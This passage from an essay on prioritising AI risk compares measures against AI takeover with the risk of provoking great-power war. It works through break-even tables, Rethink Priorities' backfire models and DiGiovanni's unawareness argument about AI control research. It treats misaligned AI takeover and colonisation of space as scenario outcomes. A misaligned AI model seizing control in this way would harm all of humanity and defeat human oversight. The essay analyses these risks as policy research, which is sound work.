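| 75 million | Impossible | 53 points |
| 1 billion | 8 points | 4 points |
| 5 billion | 1.6 points | 0.8 points |

These wars could all be fought with existing weapons, so someone who measures harm by the number of deaths can't dismiss an early preventive war just because humanity would survive it.

Ranking policies by extinction risk can give the opposite order from ranking them by expected deaths. The imaginary national project above added only 0.02 points to extinction risk, but if the early war would kill a billion people, making it 20 points more likely adds about 180 million expected deaths. The imaginary alignment research added 0.7 points to extinction risk, but it adds only about 50 million expected deaths if the wars it made deadlier would have killed a billion people anyway.

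Whether to count deaths or the risk of extinction is a moral question. People who give great weight to future generations will consider extinction far worse than the loss of 8 billion lives, so the extinction tables suit them better. Governments mostly answer to people alive now, so the table of deaths is probably closer to how a cautious president or general secretary would see the matter.

### Ord on combining risks

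In *The Precipice*, Ord explains that the total from several risks depends on how they overlap. Suppose one risk is 10% and another is 20%. If the smaller one occurs only in futures where the larger one also occurs, the total is 20%, and eliminating the smaller one doesn't lower it. If they never occur in the same future, the total is 30%, and eliminating the smaller one lowers it by 10 percentage points. If they are independent, the total is 28%, and eliminating the smaller one lowers it by 8 points.

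The risks of takeover and war are probably positively correlated, because intense rivalry between governments makes both more likely. A measure that prevents takeover but leaves the rivalry in place would then reduce extinction risk by less than the formula implies, since war could still cause extinction in many of the cases where takeover was prevented. Easing the rivalry would reduce both risks.

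Ord also shows that the largest risks matter more than their size suggests. If two independent risks are 10% and 90%, the total risk is 91%. Eliminating the smaller one lowers the total to 90%, while eliminating the larger one lowers it to 10%. Eliminating the larger risk therefore reduces the total by 81 times as much, although that risk is only nine times as large.

This helps explain why people who think takeover is almost certain are so willing to risk war. Suppose the chance of war is 10%, and a war would have a 10% chance of causing extinction. A one-point cut in takeover risk then offsets an 11-point rise in the chance of war if takeover risk starts at 10%, a 19-point rise if it starts at 50%, and a 90-point rise if it starts at 90%. In the last case, the cut would be worth making even if it raised the chance of war almost to 100%. Yudkowsky's ranking of AI above nuclear war fits this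 pattern. His critics can accept his arithmetic and still reject the ranking by disputing his estimate of takeover risk.

High risk from other sources makes preventing any one catastrophe less valuable, because another would probably end humanity's future soon afterwards. Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, credits this point to Ord and the philosopher David Thorstad. It affects how much anyone should spend on preventing takeover or war, but it doesn't much affect the value of preventing one relative to the other, because it reduces both values by about the same proportion.

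### Published models that allow for backfire

In 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, built a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model that accounts for the chance that a project meant to reduce existential risk makes things worse. Users enter a range for each uncertain quantity. The software randomly draws a value from each range 150,000 times and calculates a result for each draw. In most draws the project makes no difference, but in some it saves humanity, and in others it causes an extinction that would not otherwise have happened.

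The model's standard example is an AI safety "megaproject" costing between $8 billion and $28 billion, with the following settings:

| Setting | Default value |
|---|---|
| Chance of no effect | 97.3% |
| Chance that an effect, if there is one, is good | 70% |
| Chance that an effect, if there is one, is bad | 30% |
| Size of a bad effect compared with a good one | 30% |

Overall, the project has about a 1.9% chance of lowering extinction risk and a 0.8% chance of raising it. Because a bad effect would be smaller than a good one, the possibility of backfire reduces the expected gain by only about 13%. A bad effect would have to be 2.3 times as large as a good one to cancel the expected gain.

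If success cuts takeover risk by one percentage point, the default 30% backfire adds 0.3 points to extinction risk. With takeover risk at 10%, this equals a rise of about 33 points in the chance of war if such a war has a 1% chance of causing extinction, or about 3.3 points if it has a 10% chance. The default is therefore pessimistic if new weapons are no worse than most forecasters expect, and plausible if they make war ten times as likely to cause extinction.

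But the default values are placeholders that aren't based on evidence about war. In the discussion below Shiller's *Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model* (2023), which introduced the tool, a developer said that users should take all the defaults lightly. A reader had asked why the megaproject was more likely to have no effect than a small project, when spending billions should make both success and backfire more likely, and the developer agreed with this reasoning. It also applies to the measures compared here, because an enforced halt could prevent a takeover or provoke a war far more easily than a research grant could.

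The model also treats success and backfire as mutually exclusive, so each draw produces a benefit, a harm or neither. But a measure could make takeover less likely and war more likely in the same future. Representing both effects would require separate terms for the two dangers, as in the break-even formula.

A small chance of harm can matter a great deal to a cautious donor. In one run with the default settings, the megaproject produced the equivalent of 154 years of healthy life per $1,000 on average. When the software gave extra weight to bad or wasted outcomes, some scores were negative, and the lowest was −56.

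Clatterbuck, who works at Rethink Priorities, describes a study in which her colleague Laura Duffy compared 12 imaginary projects over the next 120 to 180 years. Any effect had a 10% chance of being harmful in some projects and a 45% chance in others. In three pairs of otherwise identical projects, the expected reduction in risk was about half as large at 45% as at 10%. Clatterbuck concludes that a project expected to reduce risk by a very large amount can withstand a decent chance of backfire, but that for more realistic projects the chance and size of a backfire are extremely important. In surveys she cites, researchers estimate that an effective project would reduce existential risk by 0.001 to 0.1 percentage points per $1 billion. The 0.1-point column of the break-even table is therefore at the optimistic end of their range for $1 billion.

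### Inputs that move together

Rethink Priorities warns that its 2023 model draws every input independently, and that correlations between the inputs could reverse its conclusions. Any calculation that uses an average increase in the chance of war and an average lethality has the same problem.

Suppose there is an even chance that states will build self-spreading weapons, and that a great-power war would have a 19% chance of causing extinction if they do and a 1% chance if they don't, for an average of 10%. Suppose also that a measure to reduce the risk of AI takeover raises the chance of war by an average of 5 percentage points. Multiplying the averages gives 0.5 points of added extinction risk. But if the chance of war rises only in futures with the new weapons, it rises by 10 points there, and the added risk is 0.95 points. If it rises only in futures without them, the added risk is 0.05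 points.

A preventive war, which would probably come early, looks more like the last case, while an arms race that produced the weapons and the war together would look more like the case before it. Analysts therefore need to estimate the deadliness of the particular war a measure might cause. In this example, using an average for all wars this century could make the estimate wrong by a factor of ten. There is also the deeper objection that such inputs are arbitrary.

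Rethink Priorities' newer model does not solve this problem. *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund* (2026) introduces a charitable fund that divides donations among causes by combining 14 sets of moral and factual assumptions. The fund's model can treat risk in eight ways, one of which gives significant extra weight to avoiding harm. But Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* acknowledges that when a project grows, the model cannot distinguish a lower chance of success from a higher chance of backfire. It also describes the division of total extinction risk among AI, biological and nuclear causes as "genuinely uncertain", and says that small changes in the shares can shift a significant part of the fund's money.

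The model leaves out "flow-through effects", the indirect results of a project, according to Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions*. The organisation hopes to add them later in 2026. A war provoked by an AI safety measure would be one such effect.

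## Can anyone know whether the total effect is good?

A break-even calculation shows how much extra danger of war would cancel a fall in takeover risk, but it requires numerical estimates. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that nobody can make these estimates precisely enough if the aim is to make the world better overall. AI safety work could fail, for example, by leading to a great-power war with novel weapons of mass destruction, he writes.

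DiGiovanni is writing for impartial altruists, people who count everyone's welfare equally, however far away or far in the future they live. For them, the effects of an AI policy include what happens to people, animals and perhaps conscious machines over millions of years, and whether other civilisations would make better or worse use of the parts of space that humans never reached. He concludes that impartial altruists have no reason to prefer AI safety work to doing nothing, or the reverse. If he is right, they can't cite the danger of war as a decisive reason against a treaty or a national project.

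### Two requirements

An AI safety measure is meant to change some target, such as the chance of takeover. DiGiovanni thinks the measure has to meet two conditions to do good, a distinction he credits to the researcher Anni Leskelä. The first, which he calls outcome robustness, is that changing the target is good overall. The second, which he calls implementation robustness, is that the measure changes the target in the intended direction without side effects that outweigh the benefit.

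Outcome robustness can fail even if takeover is bad, because whatever happens instead might be worse. Cruel human rulers who spread through space could do more harm than some AI systems would. Implementation robustness can fail if safety work makes AI companies complacent and so raises the risk of takeover, or if it lowers that risk but raises another, such as the risk of war.

Disputes over chip controls, threats of sabotage and enforced treaties are mostly about implementation. The people involved generally agree that takeover would be terrible but disagree about the measures' other effects. Redwood's guess that three-quarters of takeovers would leave survivors bears on outcome robustness, because it makes takeover look less bad compared with a war that kills everyone.

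### Unawareness and imprecise probabilities

Some possible outcomes have not occurred to us at all, and we can describe others only in outline. This problem, called unawareness, differs from not knowing how a die will land, because we can list all six results of a roll in advance. "Misaligned AI takes over", for example, covers futures in which the AI leaves humans nothing and futures in which it leaves them 1% of the reachable universe. One reasonable person might give these weights of 80% and 20%, and another might reverse them, so they would disagree about how bad takeover is.

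DiGiovanni represents this kind of ignorance with ranges of probabilities. Suppose a measure will either prevent one war or start one of the same size. If it has a 60% chance of preventing a war and a 40% chance of starting one, it prevents 0.2 wars on average. But suppose the evidence supports any chance of preventing a war from 40% to 70%, and gives no reason to pick one figure over another. The average result is then anywhere from 0.2 extra wars to 0.4 wars prevented.

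Under DiGiovanni's rule, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value at every point in the range. Neither acting nor doing nothing meets that condition here, so he calls them incomparable. If the range were 55% to 70%, acting would be better.

Calling two options incomparable is different from calling them equally good. If they were exactly equal, any small advantage would make one better. In the example, a side benefit as good as preventing 0.01 of a war would shift the range only slightly, so that it ran from 0.19 extra wars to 0.41 wars prevented, and the rule still wouldn't rank the options.

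DiGiovanni gives two reasons why the ranges for AI safety work should be wide. The first is that nobody knows how to value the "catch-all", the outcomes nobody has thought of. For example, someone who campaigns for the welfare of AI systems might realise for the first time that public sympathy could help a misaligned AI take over. It is unclear whether she should then expect the campaign's other undiscovered effects to be worse too, and by how much. The second reason is that the effects she has thought of may be a biased sample, because people may think of benefits first if they like to act and dangers first if they are cautious.

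The second reason is that dividing the future into finer categories helps only a little. Ten yes-or-no questions about how AI develops would produce 1,024 categories, and each would still contain futures of very different value.

### DiGiovanni's calculation

DiGiovanni applies this to research on AI control, the methods for limiting the harm a misaligned system can do. He sorts the long-run future into four outcomes, gives each a range of values, and shows that the research can look good or bad depending on which values within those ranges are used. The last column lists the values he uses in the pair of calculations most relevant to war.

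| Outcome | Range of values | Value in this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes over and colonises space | 0 to 1 | 0.1 |
| Fairly benevolent humans colonise space | 0.2 to 2 | 0.6 |
| Fairly malevolent humans colonise space | −0.5 to 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Anything else, including extinction through war | −0.2 to 1.5 | −0.2 |

In both versions, the research lowers the probability of takeover by 0.002. The difference is in what happens instead.

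| What replaces takeover | Change in chance of takeover | Change in chance of a good human future | Change in chance of anything else | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only good human futures | −0.002 | +0.0020 | 0 | +0.0010 |
| Mostly other outcomes | −0.002 | +0.0004 | +0.0016 | −0.0003 |

In the first row, the research lowers the expected value from takeovers by 0.0002 (0.002 × 0.1) and raises the expected value from good human futures by 0.0012 (0.002 × 0.6). In the second row, it lowers the value from takeovers by the same amount but raises the value from good futures by only 0.00024, while the other outcomes subtract 0.00032.

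The second result is negative because "anything else" has a value of −0.2. If it were 0, which is still lower than the value of takeover, the same changes in probability would give a gain of 0.00004. If it were 1.5, the top of DiGiovanni's range, the gain would be about 0.0024, more than in the first row. An extinction that allowed a better civilisation from elsewhere to replace ours would then count as a benefit of the research.

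The second row could describe displacement without any backfire: people escape takeover only to die in a war that was coming anyway. The result can still be negative because takeover has a higher value in this calculation than the outcome that replaces it. Backfire would also reduce the chance of a good human future. If, for example, the research lowered the probability of takeover by 0.002 and of a good future by 0.001, and raised the probability of anything else by 0.003, the net value would be −0.0014, or −0.0008 if "anything else" were worth 0.

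War alone is unlikely to produce the figures in the second row. If the chance of war is 40% and the chance that such a war kills everyone is 1%, only 0.4% of the futures saved from takeover would end in extinction through war. In the second row, 80% of them end in something other than a human future in space. Control research would have to raise the chance of war by 16 percentage points for backfire to account for the whole 0.0016, which is hard to believe of methods for monitoring AI systems inside a company. So the row depends mostly on other outcomes, including ones nobody has imagined.

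### Why DiGiovanni won't average the results

DiGiovanni says his exact numbers are "pulled out of thin air" and that this is the point, because nobody has grounds for more precise ones. He also rejects averaging the results, because nobody knows enough to justify any particular weights.

If we average his examples, the answer depends on which ones he happened to write down. The average of the two results above is about +0.0004, which favours the research. In a second pair, changing the value of a benevolent human future from 2 to 0.2 moves the result from +0.0058 to −0.0122. In a third, the result is +0.0005 if the research lowers the probability of takeover by 0.005, and −0.0045 if it raises it by the same amount. The average of all six results is about −0.0016, which counts against the research.

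But the ends of his ranges are invented too. If the lowest value for "anything else" were −0.02 instead of −0.2, the war-related pair would no longer change sign. The calculation shows what would follow if people knew as little as DiGiovanni thinks they do, but not that they know so little. Most of his critics either think people know more or disagree with him about whether every consequence has to count.

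In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of his argument. The call for entries (PhilEvents, *CFP*) offered up to $50,000 for a decisive critique or an original solution, plus smaller prizes. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports 76 essays. Elliott Thornley won first prize with *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*. Magnus Vinding shared second place with a writer using the name Impartial Partially.

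The judges did not award the large prize. Aldred and Tremlett report that the judges saw some promise in the winning essays but had not significantly changed their minds. That is weak evidence for the argument, because DiGiovanni himself was one of the three judges and another, Jesse Clifton, had contributed some of the argument's key points.

### Acting on a best guess

One entrant argued that unawareness affects every decision. A person about to eat a sandwich can't rule out dangers that nobody has thought of, but still has good reason to eat it. Forecasters make useful predictions about wars and elections without listing everything that could happen. Mathematicians often sense that a statement is true long before anyone can prove it. So people can have good reasons for a best guess even when they can't state those reasons.

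DiGiovanni accepts that nobody has exact probabilities for everyday decisions either, but thinks the errors there are usually too small to change the choice. Someone deciding whether to eat a sandwich can rely on familiar causes and a long record of success, but nobody has any experience of how a superintelligence would shape the distant future.

Forecasts of extinction partly support DiGiovanni. Experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about engineered pathogens after months of debate. But it can be clear whether the net effect raises or lowers extinction risk even when forecasts differ widely. The highest forecast of the chance that a war would cause extinction was about 4%. Even then, if takeover would kill everyone, the chance of war would have to rise by about 27 percentage points to cancel a one-point cut in takeover risk. Someone who asks only whether alignment research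 raises or lowers the risk of extinction, a much narrower question than DiGiovanni's, can therefore have a reasonable best guess.

Another entry, mostly a short story, is about where the line falls between decisions people understand well enough and decisions they don't. Its first case is refusing to press a button that would certainly kill everyone. Later cases include stopping an American president from launching a nuclear first strike on Russia, and persuading the US government to spend more on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Each case adds ways for a good intention to fail. For example, survivors of a nuclear war might be more careful, and a rival might see American spending as part of a hostile strategy. One character expects the line to come before any choice that real people face, but can't say exactly where. The entrant leaves the question open and calls it a potential weakness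 in DiGiovanni's argument.

DiGiovanni's reasoning faces a serious difficulty. If it gives no grounds for stopping a first strike on Russia, most people will conclude that something is wrong with it. If it does, its defenders have to explain why those grounds don't also support a hotline that makes such a strike less likely. They could say that the hotline has more unknown effects, but they would need to show that those effects are large enough to change the conclusion.

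### Greaves and MacAskill on how much imprecision matters

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most. In a 2021 passage that DiGiovanni quotes, they say that no plausible degree of imprecision in the probabilities would undermine their case. They think no reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which work to reduce AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100.

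That figure equals one life saved per $100,000. Clatterbuck cites researchers' estimates that an effective project would reduce existential risk by at least 0.001 percentage points per $1 billion. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive today, that reduction would save 80,000 lives on average, or 0.008 lives per $100. So even the lowest of those estimates is eight times Greaves and MacAskill's figure, without counting future generations.

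But these estimates assume that the project lowers the risk. If the same $1 billion could instead raise it by 0.001 percentage points, the result could be anywhere from 80,000 lives lost to at least 80,000 saved. Counting future generations makes both numbers larger, but it doesn't rule out a loss.

DiGiovanni argues that Greaves and MacAskill underestimate the potential for backfire, and his argument is stronger than theirs on this point. They show that the benefits of successful AI safety work could be large enough to matter even if people are very unsure of their size. But they would also need evidence that the work is more likely to help than harm, which has to come from studying particular measures.

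### Extrapolating from known effects

If most of the known effects of alignment research are good, the unknown ones might be good too, or might at least cancel each other out. DiGiovanni replies that the known effects may be a biased sample, and that not knowing which way the bias goes doesn't justify treating it as zero.

DiGiovanni illustrates the point with the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, which nearly 34,000 people signed. If the number later reached 40,000, someone who had thought the arguments for and against a pause were exactly balanced should slightly favour a pause. He thinks someone with no idea how to weigh the arguments should still have no idea. The entrant who defended best guesses answered that if the number had grown faster than he expected, he would have learned something.

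Both claims can be true, because the extra signatures could make a pause look slightly better at every point in a range of probabilities, even if the pause still looks good at some points and bad at others. The disagreement is therefore about whether such a range is the right way to describe someone's beliefs.

Past attempts to help the distant future are not very encouraging. Greaves and MacAskill themselves imagine people in the Middle Ages with this aim, who would probably have missed the importance of science and might have tried to spread Christianity by force.

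One entry gave a more specific reason to extrapolate, which is that some actions tend to keep their value over time, with education as the main example. What students learn helps them learn more and notice mistakes, and even selfish people have reasons to prevent the worst results of what others have learned, so a good start is more likely to continue than to turn into a disaster. A reader replied that education might help people who want to speed up AI as much as people who want to make it safe.

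Governments do correct AI policies in this way. The United States has both tightened and loosened its chip controls, and a government can end a dialogue that leaks too much information. But nobody can correct a policy after a war that kills everyone. So extrapolation is more convincing for measures whose harm would appear gradually, such as talks or short delays, than for an air strike on a nuclear power, which could do its worst harm within hours.

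### When a measure is better than doing nothing

A measure can be clearly better than doing nothing without being clearly better than the other options. DiGiovanni makes this point in an appendix, and we can apply it to two measures that governments might consider. Suppose a crisis hotline is worth between 1 and 2 points, an enforced halt between −50 and 100, and doing nothing 0. DiGiovanni's rule gives a reason to choose the hotline over doing nothing, because even the hotline's lowest value is above 0. But the halt is incomparable with both, because it could be far better or far worse than either, so the rule gives no reason to choose the hotline over the halt.

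Most governments would probably choose the hotline because its worst result is better. But that reasoning requires a principle beyond DiGiovanni's rule, such as giving extra weight to avoiding harm. An official who rejected that principle could follow the rule and still choose the halt.

The hotline could also become harder to justify if it drew support away from the halt. If the halt were worth 100 points, a hotline campaign that prevented it would do great harm. Under DiGiovanni's rule, the campaign would then no longer be clearly better than doing nothing.

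### Setting aside effects that nobody can assess

Another reply, called bracketing, is to decide by the effects we can assess and ignore the rest. For example, a hotline makes accidental war less likely, but nobody can say how it would affect other civilisations millions of years from now. On this view, the lower risk of war is a reason to set up the hotline, and the unknown effects on those civilisations don't count for or against it.

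DiGiovanni's main objection is that the answer depends on how someone groups the effects. One official might support an enforced halt because its effect on the risk of takeover seems clear, while its effect on the risk of war seems too uncertain to count. Another might count only the effect on war, since wars are familiar and takeovers are not, and oppose the same halt.

One entry tried to avoid this by drawing the line for moral reasons. It counts harm to anyone who will ever live, but gives no weight to the loss of people who might never exist. Philosophers drew this line long before this dispute, to explain why parents have a duty not to create a child who would suffer terribly but no duty to create a happy one. The line doesn't depend on how well we can forecast, so nobody can accuse its defenders of moving it to get a convenient answer.

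On this view, takeover and war matter because of the people they would harm, not because they would prevent a vast future population. That makes much of the uncertainty about how good the distant future would have been irrelevant. The view also implies that nobody would be wronged if everyone freely chose to have no more children and humanity died out peacefully. The entrant accepts this implication, though many people would reject it.

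The entrant also accepts that anyone proposing an AI safety measure must show that it lowers the danger to people. So this kind of bracketing makes outcome robustness easier to establish, but it does not settle whether a particular measure would provoke a war.

### Karnofsky's slim odds

Holden Karnofsky agrees that AI safety work can easily do harm. In the interview excerpts in *Quotes*, he says a promising alignment method might draw researchers away from one that would have worked, and a safety researcher might annoy someone important and turn that person against the cause. He says even giving a government more options isn't neutral, because nobody knows who will be in power when it uses them. He continues the work anyway, though he thinks the odds that it does good may be barely better than even.

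When the stakes are high, a project can be worth pursuing even if it is only slightly more likely to help than to harm. Suppose a project has a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of doing equal harm. Its expected benefit is 2% of what it would achieve if it succeeded, which could be a great deal if success means preventing extinction. But if the harm would be 5% larger than the benefit, the expected result is slightly negative.

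DiGiovanni would ask how anyone could know that the chance is 51% rather than 49%. If the evidence supports anything from 45% to 57%, his rule gives no reason to go ahead. In his comments on Karnofsky's remarks, he adds that people should allow for harms and benefits they have not yet discovered.

Karnofsky's attitude makes most sense for work that people can change as they learn. A researcher who sees a method making companies complacent can warn them or stop promoting it. If she notices harm early enough, her successes can do more good than her failures do harm, even if both are equally common. His attitude makes less sense for a measure that might lead quickly to war, because people may have no chance to learn from the mistake.

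### If people alive now matter most

DiGiovanni's argument applies to people who want to count every effect on everyone. A voter or minister who cares mainly about people alive today can ignore distant civilisations and most of what happens after this century. For them, takeovers and wars that kill people are plainly bad, so outcome robustness is much less of a problem. They still need to know whether a measure would make war more likely, and by how much.

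Suppose a measure cuts the chance of takeover by one percentage point, and a takeover would kill half of the 8 billion people alive, as Redwood guesses it would on average. The cut would prevent 40 million expected deaths from takeover. The table adjusts this figure for the expected war deaths the measure would cause or prevent, using invented ranges for its effect on the chance of war.

| Effect on the chance of war | Deaths if war happens | Expected lives saved overall |
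|---|---|---|
| Between 1 point lower and 1 point higher | 1 billion | 30 to 50 million |
| Between 1 point lower and 1 point higher | 5 billion | −10 to 90 million |
| Between 10 points lower and 20 points higher | 1 billion | −160 to 140 million |

In the first row, the measure saves lives throughout the range, so even under DiGiovanni's rule it would be better than doing nothing. Technical research that has little effect on relations between governments might fit this row. An enforced halt might fit the last row, where the answer depends on whether the great powers join willingly. Evidence could narrow that range. Governments can find out whether a rival is willing to negotiate, or how it reacts to a smaller measure, before they risk a larger one.

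This advantage partly disappears if superintelligence could greatly extend people's lives. Bostrom assumes that an aligned superintelligence might let people alive today live for about 1,400 years on average. Anyone who expects that has a personal stake in events many centuries away, so many of the unknown effects that DiGiovanni worries about would matter to them too.
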